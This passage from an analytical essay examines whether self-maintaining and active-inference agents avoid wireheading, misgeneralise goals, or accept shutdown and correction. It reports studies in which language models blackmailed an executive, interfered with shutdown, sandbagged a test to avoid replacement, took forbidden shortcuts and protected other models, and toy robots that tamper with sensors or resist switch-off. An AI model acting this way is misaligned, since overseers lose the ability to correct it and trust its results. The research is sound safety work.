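The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because the box's output comes from a program the agent wrote, so it can't help the agent find out which world it is in. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit general AI best. It might not suit an owner who wants a clean kitchen, though, because the agent has no reason to do anything with the kitchen except study it. Active inference agents also have some motive to seek knowledge, because expected free energy includes information gain, but in the battery example their preferences outweighed it.

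Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so an agent can in effect die. They add a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code. They expect it to generally avoid the box, because it needs accurate information about threats. This supports the idea that self-maintenance keeps an agent from tampering with its sensors. They also show that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. If an action has led to the temporary deletion of its code, the agent may eventually stop taking that action permanently and never find out whether it has become safe.

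Mortality doesn't stop the other agents from tampering with their inputs. If the reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward while still seeing everything else, and the only threat is replacement by a program that produces zero reward, its best policy is to fix the reward at the maximum and otherwise behave exactly like the survival agent. To delude itself, the goal-seeking agent has to block its own view of the real world, which is dangerous, but it may first reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

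### Preferences over beliefs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. They ask when either is an instrumental goal, meaning that the agent can bring it about and that doing so would raise its observed reward.

In their example of input tampering, an agent in a grid world should bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

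One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, an idea Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard. In the grid world, the agent can later clear the pictures from its view, so a model trained to predict future observations predicts better if it tracks where the real diamonds are. A reward based on that part of the model can exclude the fakes. Moving from the first row of the battery table to the second makes the same change.

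The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The observations must also reveal progress on the task at least some of the time, or the beliefs will not represent it. In an active inference agent, the preference table replaces the reward function, and a designer who misjudges which learned pattern means "battery full" recreates the problem in the third row.

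Active inference has one modest advantage against sensor tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less incentive to tamper with the observations that determine its reward if it also uses them to plan, because falsifying them deprives it of information it may need. Active inference agents normally use one stream of observations for both purposes. But a robot loses little information by overwriting its battery gauge if it can also judge the battery level from how fast its motors turn.

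An active inference agent could also try to rewrite its preference table so that it preferred its current situation. It has little reason to do so if it scores every plan with its present preferences. A plan that would leave it content with an empty battery still scores badly if it now prefers a charged one. Everitt and colleagues analyse the same design in reinforcement learning, where the agent evaluates the future with its current reward function. They find that such an agent has no instrumental goal to corrupt that function, though it may have one to preserve it. Both methods can therefore use this protection.

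A more direct solution is to keep the sensors out of the agent's reach. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that preventing wireheading requires an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. This is hard to combine with self-maintenance, because a robot that looks after its own body has to clean, calibrate and replace its sensors.

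### Does the need to survive keep an agent honest?

Supporters of self-maintenance can reply that the robot with the overwritten gauge will soon stop working. An animal that misled itself about its energy reserves would starve, so evolution has removed animals with that tendency. A reward maximiser faces no such penalty, because a false reward satisfies its objective as well as a real one.

The argument is sound, but only for the variables that the agent's survival depends on. Suppose a cleaning robot has preferences about both its battery level and the reading on its dirt sensor. If it falsifies the battery gauge, it will run out of power and stop. But covering the dirt sensor lets it stay by the charger and save the energy cleaning takes, so its interest in survival slightly favours tampering. Most of what people want from a robot is like cleaning, because the robot can survive without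 doing it.

The failure also has to come soon enough to affect the agent's choice. Suppose honest maintenance earns a reward of 0.9 at every step indefinitely. Tampering earns 1 per step until the battery fails after $T$ steps, and nothing after that. With a discount factor $\gamma$, tampering earns more in total if

$$1 - \gamma^T > 0.9.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is true whenever the battery lasts at least 230 steps. If a step takes one second, the agent does better by being honest only if the battery fails within about four minutes. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 extends that limit to about 38 minutes, still shorter than many batteries last. A planner with a fixed horizon has a sharper limit. Torresan and colleagues trained grid-world agents that plan four moves ahead, and an agent with that horizon would ignore a battery that failed on the fifth move.

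An agent also can't learn from its own death, so the lesson has to come from something else, such as a model that predicts the failure, a near miss, or selection among many agents. Selection can only remove kinds of tampering that are possible while selection is happening. Everitt and colleagues describe experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes. The rats became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. Rats have vital goals if anything does, but their ancestors never had electrodes in their brains, so evolution couldn't select for a defence against this kind of tampering.

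Engineers could provide the missing lessons by giving simulated robots many ways to tamper and making the consequences follow quickly. This training would be useful, but a designer could teach an agent with an ordinary reward the same lessons by penalising tampering. In both cases, the agent learns about the kinds of tampering that somebody thought to include.

### Set points that no longer fit

An agent with accurate sensors can still pursue the wrong goal, as the human appetite for sugar shows. For most of human history, sweet food was mainly fruit and honey, and a taste for sweetness led people to energy that was often scarce. Shops now sell sugar cheaply in almost any quantity, and artificial sweeteners provide the taste with hardly any energy. The appetite still works and people are very good at satisfying it, but the connection between sweetness and what the body needs has changed,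 much as the connection between the coin and the right-hand wall changed in CoinRun.

This appetite is a proxy that natural selection fitted to past environments. People have to maintain themselves to survive, but that has not been enough to correct it. The harm from too much sugar usually takes years to appear, so it gives people little feedback when they choose what to eat.

A robot's set point can fail in the same way. A 12-volt lead-acid battery rests at about 12.6 volts when full, so a robot might learn to keep its voltage at that level. If its owner then fitted a lithium iron phosphate battery, which stays above 12.6 volts until it is nearly empty, the robot would keep its voltage at the set point and still run out of power. Its sensor would be accurate and its set point unchanged, but 12.6 volts would no longer indicate a full battery.

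Agents that learn their own preferences have another problem, because early accidents can determine their goals. The 2019 comparison *Active inference* removed the FrozenLake agent's preferences and let it form new ones from the outcomes it observed. An agent that falls into the hole stays there for the rest of the episode and keeps observing the same outcome. Some agents fell in early and came to prefer the hole, while others found the Frisbee first and came to prefer that. In a further test, the agent also had to learn how its observations depended on its location. It explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

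The paper describes such an agent as concluding that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". It treats this as a success, because the agent's purpose under active inference is to persist with a consistent pattern of behaviour. That standard is coherent for a theory of living things, but it doesn't help an engineer who wanted the agent to reach the Frisbee.

Learned preferences are also least reliable when training is most uniform. Sajid and colleagues found that their agents formed confident preferences in a constant environment and stayed uncertain in a changing one. Suppose such an agent learned in the original CoinRun levels, where the coin was always next to the wall. After 100 episodes that ended at the coin, it would have counted the coin and the wall 100 times each, so it would strongly prefer both. If the two were later separated, its experience would give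 it no reason to favour the coin. Staying uncertain in a changing environment offers some protection, because the agent has less reason to pursue a wrong preference single-mindedly.

### When the model redraws its states

Preferences over inferred states protect against some tampering, but they depend on those states keeping their meaning. As a capable agent learns, its model may start to divide the world into different states.

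The simplest case is a change of labels. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After more training, the same belief might appear as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old order would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that foresees this may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. Designers can avoid that incentive by building an agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use, but someone still has to update the reward function when the model changes.

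A subtler problem arises when an agent's model becomes more detailed. Suppose a household robot has two states for the kitchen, "tidy" with a preference of 0.8 and "messy" with 0.2. The robot later learns to distinguish two kinds of tidy kitchen, one that is clean and one with the mess hidden in the cupboards. The designer never specified how to divide the 0.8 between them. If the robot splits it equally, the new preferences are 0.4 for clean, 0.4 for hidden mess and 0.2 for visible mess.

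| Plan | Risk with the old states | Risk with the new states |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the kitchen | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| Clean half the time and hide the mess half the time | 0.223 | 0.223 |

With the old states, the robot can't distinguish between the plans. With the new ones, it prefers to hide the mess half the time, because that is closer to the distribution it is trying to match. A reward maximiser that gave both new states the old reward would be indifferent between them, which is also bad, but it would have no positive reason to hide the mess. The robot would behave well if it put almost all of the 0.8 on the clean kitchen, but that would require information about what its owner meant by "tidy", which neither the old preference table nor the need to keep itself running provides.

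### Tests of homeostatic learners in changing conditions

Self-maintenance could still help if it made agents quicker to notice that an old rule had stopped working. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested this idea in *Need is All You Need* with a small neural network that recognises images, using one collection of handwritten digits and one of clothing pictures. The network regulates its own learning rate, which controls how much each example changes it.

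In the digit version, the digits 0 to 4 lower the learning rate and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network identifies the current digit and decides whether to "ingest" it. It simulates two copies of itself on its most recent images, one with the altered learning rate and one with the current rate, and accepts the digit if the altered copy classifies those images more accurately. Man and colleagues argue that this gives the network "skin in the game", because its ability to learn depends on the objects it has to recognise.

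They then changed the rules during training by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen classes, so that every image of a zero might now have the label "nine". They compared the homeostatic network with one that had a constant learning rate and one whose rate changed at random, and ran each 20 times:

| Rate of label swaps | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The constant rate was the most accurate, with the homeostatic network slightly behind |
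| Up to about 10 per pass through the data | The homeostatic network was still only marginally less accurate |
| 500 per pass, or one every 100 images | The constant-rate network fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving |

The homeostatic network had the best average accuracy when periods of rapid and slow change alternated. It raised its learning rate quickly when swaps became frequent but tended not to lower it afterwards, which may have hurt its accuracy in periods of slow change.

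Man and colleagues acknowledge that both collections consist of small, simple images, that the network saw the same images many times, and that they did not compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate, such as Adam. The missing comparison matters most, because the result may have little to do with vulnerability. In their published pseudocode, the network's guess at the digit determines whether it tries a higher or a lower learning rate, and it keeps the change only if accuracy on recent images improves. A wrong guess therefore affects only which change the network tries. An ordinary program that tried small changes to its learning rate and kept the helpful ones would do much the same. Comparing the network with such a program would show whether the digits' effects on the network add anything.

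The experiment also doesn't test goal misgeneralisation. After every swap, the network keeps receiving the correct labels, so it has the information it needs to relearn. A faster learning rate during training would not have helped the CoinRun agent, because its training levels never separated the coin from the wall.

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025), a later proposal with the same limitation, adds three internal signals to the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. "Stress" rises when rewards are worse than the agent expected and increases the learning rate. "Curiosity" controls how randomly the agent acts, and "confidence" limits how far its behaviour changes in one update. In one test, a pole-balancing task, gravity roughly triples and the pole's mass doubles after 500 episodes. In another, the reward for a red key changes from +10 to −1, and the reward for a blue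 key changes from −1 to +10.

The agent in these tests still learns from an external reward, and its stress signal depends on that reward. If an agent kept learning in CoinRun after the coin moved, a signal like this might help it recover, because the missing reward would raise its stress. But the agent would have to fail first, and it would need a correct reward after deployment. A robot that met its own set point while neglecting its owner's wishes would register no stress.

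No published study appears to compare active inference agents with reward-trained agents on goal misgeneralisation. The nearest comparison is the FrozenLake experiment with the moving Frisbee, where the active inference agent's advantage came from its built-in model.

A fair test could use CoinRun and give neither agent advance notice that the coin might move. If the active inference agent's model represented the coin separately from the wall and a designer had put the preference on the coin, the agent should go to the coin wherever it was. If the model had learned a single state for "coin next to the wall", the preference would apply to both the coin and the wall, and the agent might well run to the wall as the original agent did.

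## Would a self-maintaining agent accept shutdown and correction?

A robot with a wrong set point does limited harm if its owner can switch it off and correct the number. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

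An agent built to keep itself going has a motive to resist being turned off. How strong that motive is depends on the agent's preferences and on whether it values staying on for its own sake or for what staying on lets it do.

### Staying on as a means

Most goals give an agent some reason to stay on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) gives the example of a chess program that aims only to win but still has a reason to avoid being shut down mid-game. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom later stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals, including self-preservation, help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.

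Fourie explains the tendency through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If a system pursues a given end over a long period, certain conditions become necessary for reaching it, and staying switched on is usually one of them. Fourie concludes that designers should expect to manage such tendencies, because technical fixes will not eliminate them.

Thorstad breaks the argument into three steps: staying on would raise an agent's chance of achieving most goals, so agents with those goals will probably try to stay on, so they will probably avoid shutdown. He objects that an agent can have many goals at once. If it also values what people want, resisting them may set back its goals more than stopping would, and the argument leaves out how the agent would weigh the two. He adds that an existential catastrophe would prevent agents from achieving most goals, so it takes further assumptions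 to show that they would resist shutdown when their own actions were about to cause one.

These are good objections to a general prediction about AI, but they are less reassuring about an agent built for self-maintenance, because its designer has already made staying on one of its goals and decided how much it counts.

### Staying on as the goal

Two robots illustrate the difference. Both score their plans by risk, the divergence between the outcomes they predict and the ones they prefer, so lower scores are better. The first robot's preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to a tidy kitchen. The kitchen is tidy 99% of the time while the robot is on and 1% of the time if it is off and nobody else cleans. The second robot's preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to being on. Each robot faces a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off. It can prevent this, but that adds 1 nat to its score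 because it uses energy and disrupts other things the robot prefers.

| What the robot prefers | Who cleans if it is off | Accept | Resist | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tidy kitchen | Nobody | 1.61 | 1.00 | Resist |
| A tidy kitchen | An equally good replacement | 0 | 1.00 | Accept |
| To be on | Nobody | 1.61 | 1.01 | Resist |
| To be on | An equally good replacement | 1.61 | 1.01 | Resist |

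The kitchen robot resists only while its work can't be done without it, so the owner can remove its motive by arranging a replacement. A replacement would not remove the self-maintaining robot's motive. The owner would have to give resistance worse consequences for the robot or change what the robot prefers, and it may resist that change too because it is also a correction.

### The preference for "on"

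The self-maintaining robot would accept the same 50% chance of shutdown if it preferred "on" less strongly. This table varies the preference, the chance of shutdown and the price of resisting:

| Preference for "on" | Chance of shutdown | Accept | Resist at a price of 1 nat | Resist at a price of 0.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 1.61 | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.02 | 1.51 | 0.71 |
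| 0.6 | 100% | 0.92 | 1.51 | 0.71 |

With a 50% chance of shutdown and a 1-nat penalty for resisting, the robot starts to resist when its preference for "on" exceeds about 0.967. The free energy principle doesn't determine whether the preference should be above or below that threshold, so the designer has to choose. A designer who wants a durable robot has a reason to set it high.

Setting a low preference $p$ for "on" gives less protection than the second row suggests. In the third row, shutdown is certain, and the robot resists if the penalty for resisting is only 0.2 nats. An agent facing certain shutdown resists whenever the penalty is below $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.41 nats at $p = 0.6$ and 4.60 nats at $p = 0.99$. A more capable agent will probably find ways to resist with a smaller penalty, so a value of $p$ that kept an early version corrigible might not keep a later one corrigible.

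The robot with a preference of 0.6 also has a motive to cause its own shutdown. Its risk is 0.51 if it is certain to stay on, 0.02 if it has a 50% chance of being shut down, and zero if that chance is 40%. Any preference between 0 and 1 gives the robot a target probability of shutdown, so none makes it indifferent to its off switch.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) seeks an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents that meet some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad explains that one of these conditions is that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. He gives the example of his dog, whose preference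 depends on what he asks. The dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks.

A designer could copy the dog by giving the robot a preference of 0.99 for being on when nobody has asked it to stop, and 0.99 for being off after a request. Obeying a request then has a risk of 0.01 nats, and ignoring it has a risk of 4.61. But if the table also gives requests themselves a preference of 0.01, a 50% chance of a request adds 1.61 nats of risk to a plan, and the robot will try to avoid its owner. The designer can prevent this by scoring only how the robot responds to requests, not whether they occur. This design is promising, but it works because the designer has written a rule that puts obedience above self-maintenance.

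Letting the agent learn the number would make matters worse. Sajid and colleagues' agents form preferences by counting what they observe, and an agent observes only while it is on. If "on" and "off" both start with a count of 1 and each observation adds 1 to "on", the preference for "on" passes 0.967 after 29 observations and reaches 0.99 after 98. To balance the counts, the designer would have to record the time the agent spends off.

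At the other extreme, *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes agents that aim to be shut down, which gives up self-maintenance entirely. The paper argues that this goal avoids some dangerous forms of instrumental convergence and provides a warning when an agent develops dangerous capabilities. It also replies to the concern that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down.

### Instrumental goals within active inference

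Some researchers sympathetic to active inference think it produces self-preservation by itself. Leventov, who defends the free energy principle against Byrnes, proposed in 2022 to equate instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy. He reasons that an agent with an indefinite future can keep improving its score by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. He also worries that a general AI might come to believe it is a free energy minimiser and put that belief ahead of the safety preferences its designers gave it.

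Leventov's concern does not apply to every agent that minimises expected free energy. The FrozenLake agent does so over at most 15 moves, and its model has no state for being switched off, so it has no basis for resisting shutdown. To act to preserve itself, an agent needs a model that includes shutdown and preferences that shutdown would frustrate. An agent that plans over an indefinite future in the real world could well have both, and Leventov's concern applies to agents of that kind.

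Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, assigns six instrumental goals to two drives, empowerment and curiosity. He attributes resource acquisition and freedom from interference to empowerment, and self-preservation to both drives together. Empowerment gives an agent a reason to stay on, because it can't affect anything once it is switched off.

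The general mapping has little support. Kapelko calls it empirical, but he reports no experiments, only that the two drives could describe every instrumental goal on his list. He admits that his definition of an agent rests on "rather weak formal grounds". He also describes the agent as seeking empowerment, but in his formula it minimises a weighted sum of curiosity and empowerment, so the weight on empowerment would have to be negative.

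Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that self-preservation is dangerous even when unintended, and that it is likely to emerge from almost any initial goal. They also warn that some operators may deploy self-preserving AI deliberately, because they underestimate the risk, accept it for profit or would like AI to replace humanity. Their alternative is a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals. Supporters of self-maintenance, unlike these operators, hope to make AI safer, but they too would be deliberately building AI that preserves itself.

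### What language models do when facing shutdown

The best evidence on shutdown comes from tests of language models, which Wen's design would also use. Nobody built these models to maintain themselves, so the tests show how much self-preserving behaviour appears without such a goal.

In the best-known experiment, which Anthropic published in June 2025, 16 models worked as email agents for fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down, and several models tried to blackmail him. As Chin notes, the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options and had not seen such behaviour in real use. Later training reduced the blackmail rate in one of Anthropic's tests from 65% to 19%, and the rate for newer Claude models is at or near zero in the original test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control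 from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this experiment and one on resistance to retraining, and rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak. One reason is that the models could preserve their goal only by acting harmfully, so they may simply have been solving the problem the scenario posed.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad reports that when the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. The same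 kind of instruction worked less well when it was placed in the developer's standing instructions, where some models still resisted in up to 97% of runs.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority. When the team made the priority clear and explained how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models it tested. It did not return when the team said a newer system would replace the model. The models in this test therefore mostly behaved like the kitchen robot with unfinished work.

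Rates are lower in ordinary-looking work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that was forbidden in most versions, such as keeping a machine running past its scheduled end or taking another team's resources. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Raising the stakes had no comparable effect, even when the agent's own existence was at stake.

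*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test so far, found much more self-preservation. It tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, accept limits or report its own fault. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, the person did not get the outcome they needed. The definition of self-preservation is broad and covers protests and delays as well as interference. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61% of its episodes, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the human, which many owners would welcome.

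Zhang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time, which helps to separate the two motives. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the self-preservation cases and the task in 30%. When the scenario threatened the agent with restricted operation instead of deletion, the share of all episodes in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the cases citing the task roughly halved and those citing its own fate did not change. The table of the two robots shows the same pattern, with a replacement satisfying one robot and making no difference to the other.

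Some comparisons don't rely on the agents' stated reasons. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Another agent deliberately did badly on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. The increase in the first comparison suggests concern for the clinic, but the increase in the second is hard to explain by unfinished work. The second agent could still be imitating characters who fear death, but that would be just as much of a problem for an owner.

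*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models using role reversal. Each model was asked whether a slightly better system should replace the current one, first when told that it was the current system and then when told that it was the candidate. Thirteen models recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second more than 40% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 3.5% of the time. Anyone told to argue for an assigned side would produce the same reversals, so the test may measure advocacy more than a wish to survive. Giving one model more time to reason reduced its rate from 69.8% to 37.9%, which also suggests that careless advocacy was part of the cause.

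These tests don't establish how often models try to preserve themselves in normal use, but they show that this behavior varies greatly between models and that training can reduce it. When a model tries to preserve itself because its work is unfinished, clearer instructions and a good replacement help. A designer who made continued operation a goal in itself would be adding a motive that those remedies don't address.

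### A wider self

Kiefer accepts that a homeostatic objective could lead a system to "want" to avoid death, because a system that strays far from its normal range is usually destroyed. But he denies that the essence of agency is preserving oneself above all else, at least if the self is defined narrowly. He thinks living things fundamentally want free movement and variety, and are only contingently attached to their particular form. He writes that clinging to one local structure no matter what is characteristic of cancer. An agent with this outlook might let itself be switched off without feeling that anything essential had ended.

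Migliarini and colleagues provide some support for this view. The models showed less bias against their successor when the researchers described it as a continuation of the model itself, and more when they described it as a competitor. Developers can easily use this finding when they replace a model.

However, the more an agent includes in its self, the more it protects. Suppose a warehouse robot identifies with its whole fleet and has a preference of 0.99 for at least one member running. It will accept its own shutdown while the others work, but it has a reason to resist a recall of the entire fleet, which the owner would need if all the robots had the same fault. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents sometimes had to shut down a related agent, such as another instance of the same model. In 70% of the cases where they showed self-preservation in these scenarios, they intervened directly.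 Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern for others or have a general aversion to harming other agents.

Kiefer's argument also applies only to mortal computers. Even there, an agent that gave little weight to preserving its own form would not necessarily defer to its owner, because it might give just as little weight to its owner's instructions.

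### Interrupting a satisfied agent

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas gives three reasons to expect homeostatic agents to be naturally interruptible. The agent is designed to assume that its set points may change, so it has little use for long-term plans. Once its variables are on target, it has no strong incentive to prevent new tasks. Its objectives can also include being agreeable and not harming its operators, which would work as a partial off switch.

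The second reason holds only if shutdown leaves the variables on target. Suppose a heating controller has a set point of 21 °C and a squared penalty for deviating from it. If switching it off in winter lets the room fall to 10 °C, the penalty rises to 121, so a controller that can foresee this has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to resist correction, because if the owner wants to lower the set point to 17 °C, its current objective gives that temperature a penalty of 16. With bounded targets, an agent has less to gain when it is near them, but shutdown can move it far from them.

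Pihlakas's first reason answers this if the agent doesn't look ahead. A controller that considers only the next minute has no reason to guard against a change tomorrow. But the homeostatic learners that Keramati and Gutkin simulated did anticipate disturbances and act before they happened, and people will want capable agents to do the same. The designer therefore has to make the agent plan ahead for disturbances such as bad weather but not for its owner's corrections, which is a separate problem from choosing a bounded objective.

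The third reason seems the strongest, though a goal of being agreeable concerns the operators, not the agent's own maintenance. Pihlakas lists as an unsolved problem how to make an agent accept new targets without resisting the change or causing it. He also suggests throttling a system gradually instead of stopping it at once. In the heating example, the first degree of cooling raises the penalty by only 1, so the controller gains little by resisting any small early step.

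### Correction as information

An agent that minimizes surprise would welcome corrections to its beliefs because they improve its model. If a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that a cleaning fluid will damage the floor, asking its owner could give it up to 0.69 nats of information, so minimizing expected free energy gives it a reason to ask.

A change to the robot's preferences is different, because the robot evaluates it using its current preferences. Suppose it prefers a tidy kitchen at 0.99, and its owner wants to move it to the garden, which would leave the kitchen tidy only half the time. By its current preferences, this is 1.61 nats worse. Even if the owner also gave it information worth 0.69 nats, accepting would still be 0.92 nats worse overall. Shutdown provides no information, because the agent makes no further observations.

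An agent that only minimises surprise, such as SMiRL, may either seek shutdown or resist it, depending on how the programmer represents its sensor readings. When the observations are separate categories, such as full and empty squares in Tetris, SMiRL's reward is never above zero. If the programmer assigns zero reward to the time after shutdown, the agent loses nothing by stopping early. With a continuous sensor, the reward can be positive. A steady reading with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a reward of about 3.7 at every step, which the agent would lose if it were shut down.

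## How could human interests enter a self-maintenance objective?

Even if a self-maintaining robot accepted every shutdown and correction, it would have no reason to do anything useful to people. Once its battery is full, its joints work and its sensors are clean, it has met every goal that self-maintenance gives it, and a chore like washing the dishes would only use up power.

Like the wolf's goals, the robot's would escape misspecification and still be the wrong goals for the people who have to live with it.

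People get useful work from organisms that maintain themselves. Yeast gives off carbon dioxide as it feeds, and the gas makes bread rise. The yeast's needs suit the baker for a few hours because the baker chooses the flour, temperature and time, and then kills the yeast in the oven. Researchers who want self-maintaining AI to benefit people similarly have to arrange for what the agent does to maintain itself to help people too. Their proposals put human interests into the agent's training data, its written instructions, its own needs or its environment.

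### Copying behaviour that people accept

A commenter on Byrnes's critique of the free energy principle worried that a reward maximiser told to end world hunger might kill all humans. The commenter suggested recording how people make decisions in some area and estimating a joint distribution $p(o,a)$ over their actions $a$ and the outcomes $o$. The recorded behaviour should be acceptable to people but need not be optimal. The agent then learns to minimise the divergence between its own actions and outcomes and the recorded ones, using the replacement for expected free energy that Millidge and colleagues proposed. If this works, the agent behaves on average like the people in the record.

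Suppose a care robot learns from 1,000 shifts by human carers. The patient was ill in 100 of them, and the carers called a nurse in 90 of those shifts and in 10 of the other 900. A robot that matches this record exactly has a risk of zero, although it leaves an ill patient without a nurse in 10 shifts out of 1,000. A robot that called the nurse whenever the patient was ill, and only then, would have a risk of 0.02 nats. Better care than the carers gave would therefore score slightly worse than matching the record.

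The commenter responds that designers could train a second agent to produce a better distribution of outcomes while keeping the distribution of actions the same, so that it does nothing drastic. This restriction may put some outcomes out of reach, so the designers would change the target gradually.

The care robot can satisfy this objective badly. Suppose the outcome data come from the nurse's reports, and the family wants reported illness to fall from 90 shifts in 1,000 to 20:

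| Per 1,000 shifts | Human carers | Robot that meets both targets |
|---|---|---|
| Patient ill, nurse called | 90 | 20 |
| Patient ill, no nurse | 10 | 80 |
| Patient well, nurse called | 10 | 80 |
| Patient well, no nurse | 890 | 820 |
| Total calls | 100 | 100 |
| Illness in the nurse's reports | 90 | 20 |

The robot calls the nurse exactly as often as the carers did, and the reports show the improvement the family asked for. But the patient is ill as often as before, and now usually has no nurse when ill. The designers could prevent this by specifying how often the robot should call *when the patient is ill*. They would then need a separate measure of illness, and would also have to decide which circumstances matter for every other action.

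Designers could instead use the same record to learn a reward function. According to the commenter, $p(o,a)$ determines a unique reward, assuming an optimal agent that can fully observe its situation, and the two approaches are about equally expressive. A careless carer, a missing variable or a false report would therefore corrupt both approaches.

However, the two kinds of agent respond differently to an error. If the estimate gives a harmful outcome a probability of 5% when it should be 1%, an agent that matches the distribution brings about that outcome 5% of the time. A maximiser whose learned reward mistakenly ranks the outcome first brings it about whenever it can. A careful estimate also gives a very low probability to outcomes that never occur in the record, so a matching agent avoids them, whereas a learned reward function might give them almost any value. Matching therefore offers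 some protection against extreme plans.

The drawback is that the agent learns only from what people have done. A reward model can also learn from their judgements, which can cover things they can't do themselves, as when a diner who can't cook says which of two soups is better. Byrnes, who likes the idea of AI that follows human norms, doubts that anyone could collect the record of human behaviour. Most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and it is often hard to tell a deliberate movement from an accidental one. An AI that invents a new device also produces outcomes that no human has produced before.

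This proposal no longer involves self-maintenance, because the agent maintains a pattern of human conduct that its designers collected and approved. Its goal is reward-free, but the designers still chose it, and the agent would remain intact if it failed to achieve that goal.

### Preferences in plain language

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) proposes that people state their preferences in words. The framework writes the four tables of an active inference agent as sentences, which a large language model reads and revises. Many agents form a hierarchy, with human values at the outermost layer. Each agent passes preferences to the agents below it, either as firm commands or with room to adapt, and the lower agents report their prediction errors back up. Wen expects a lower agent's mistakes to stay behind its Markov blanket unless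 a higher agent approves them.

Preferences written as sentences have a practical advantage over a table of numbers, because a patient's daughter could read the robot's preferences and object to one. But somebody still has to write the sentences, and every agent that passes them on has to interpret them. "Keep her comfortable" could mean pain relief, company or a warm room. If each of five layers preserves the intended meaning 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the meaning survives all five only 77% of the time. The problem may not show up in the reports sent upwards, since an agent that misreads its instruction and then achieves the goal it inferred has little error to report.

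The agents estimate free energy in words instead of calculating it from tables. The language model reasons about two equivalent formulas and repeats the analysis until its interpretations agree. This estimate has none of the mathematical guarantees of a calculation, and one model can make the same mistake in both interpretations.

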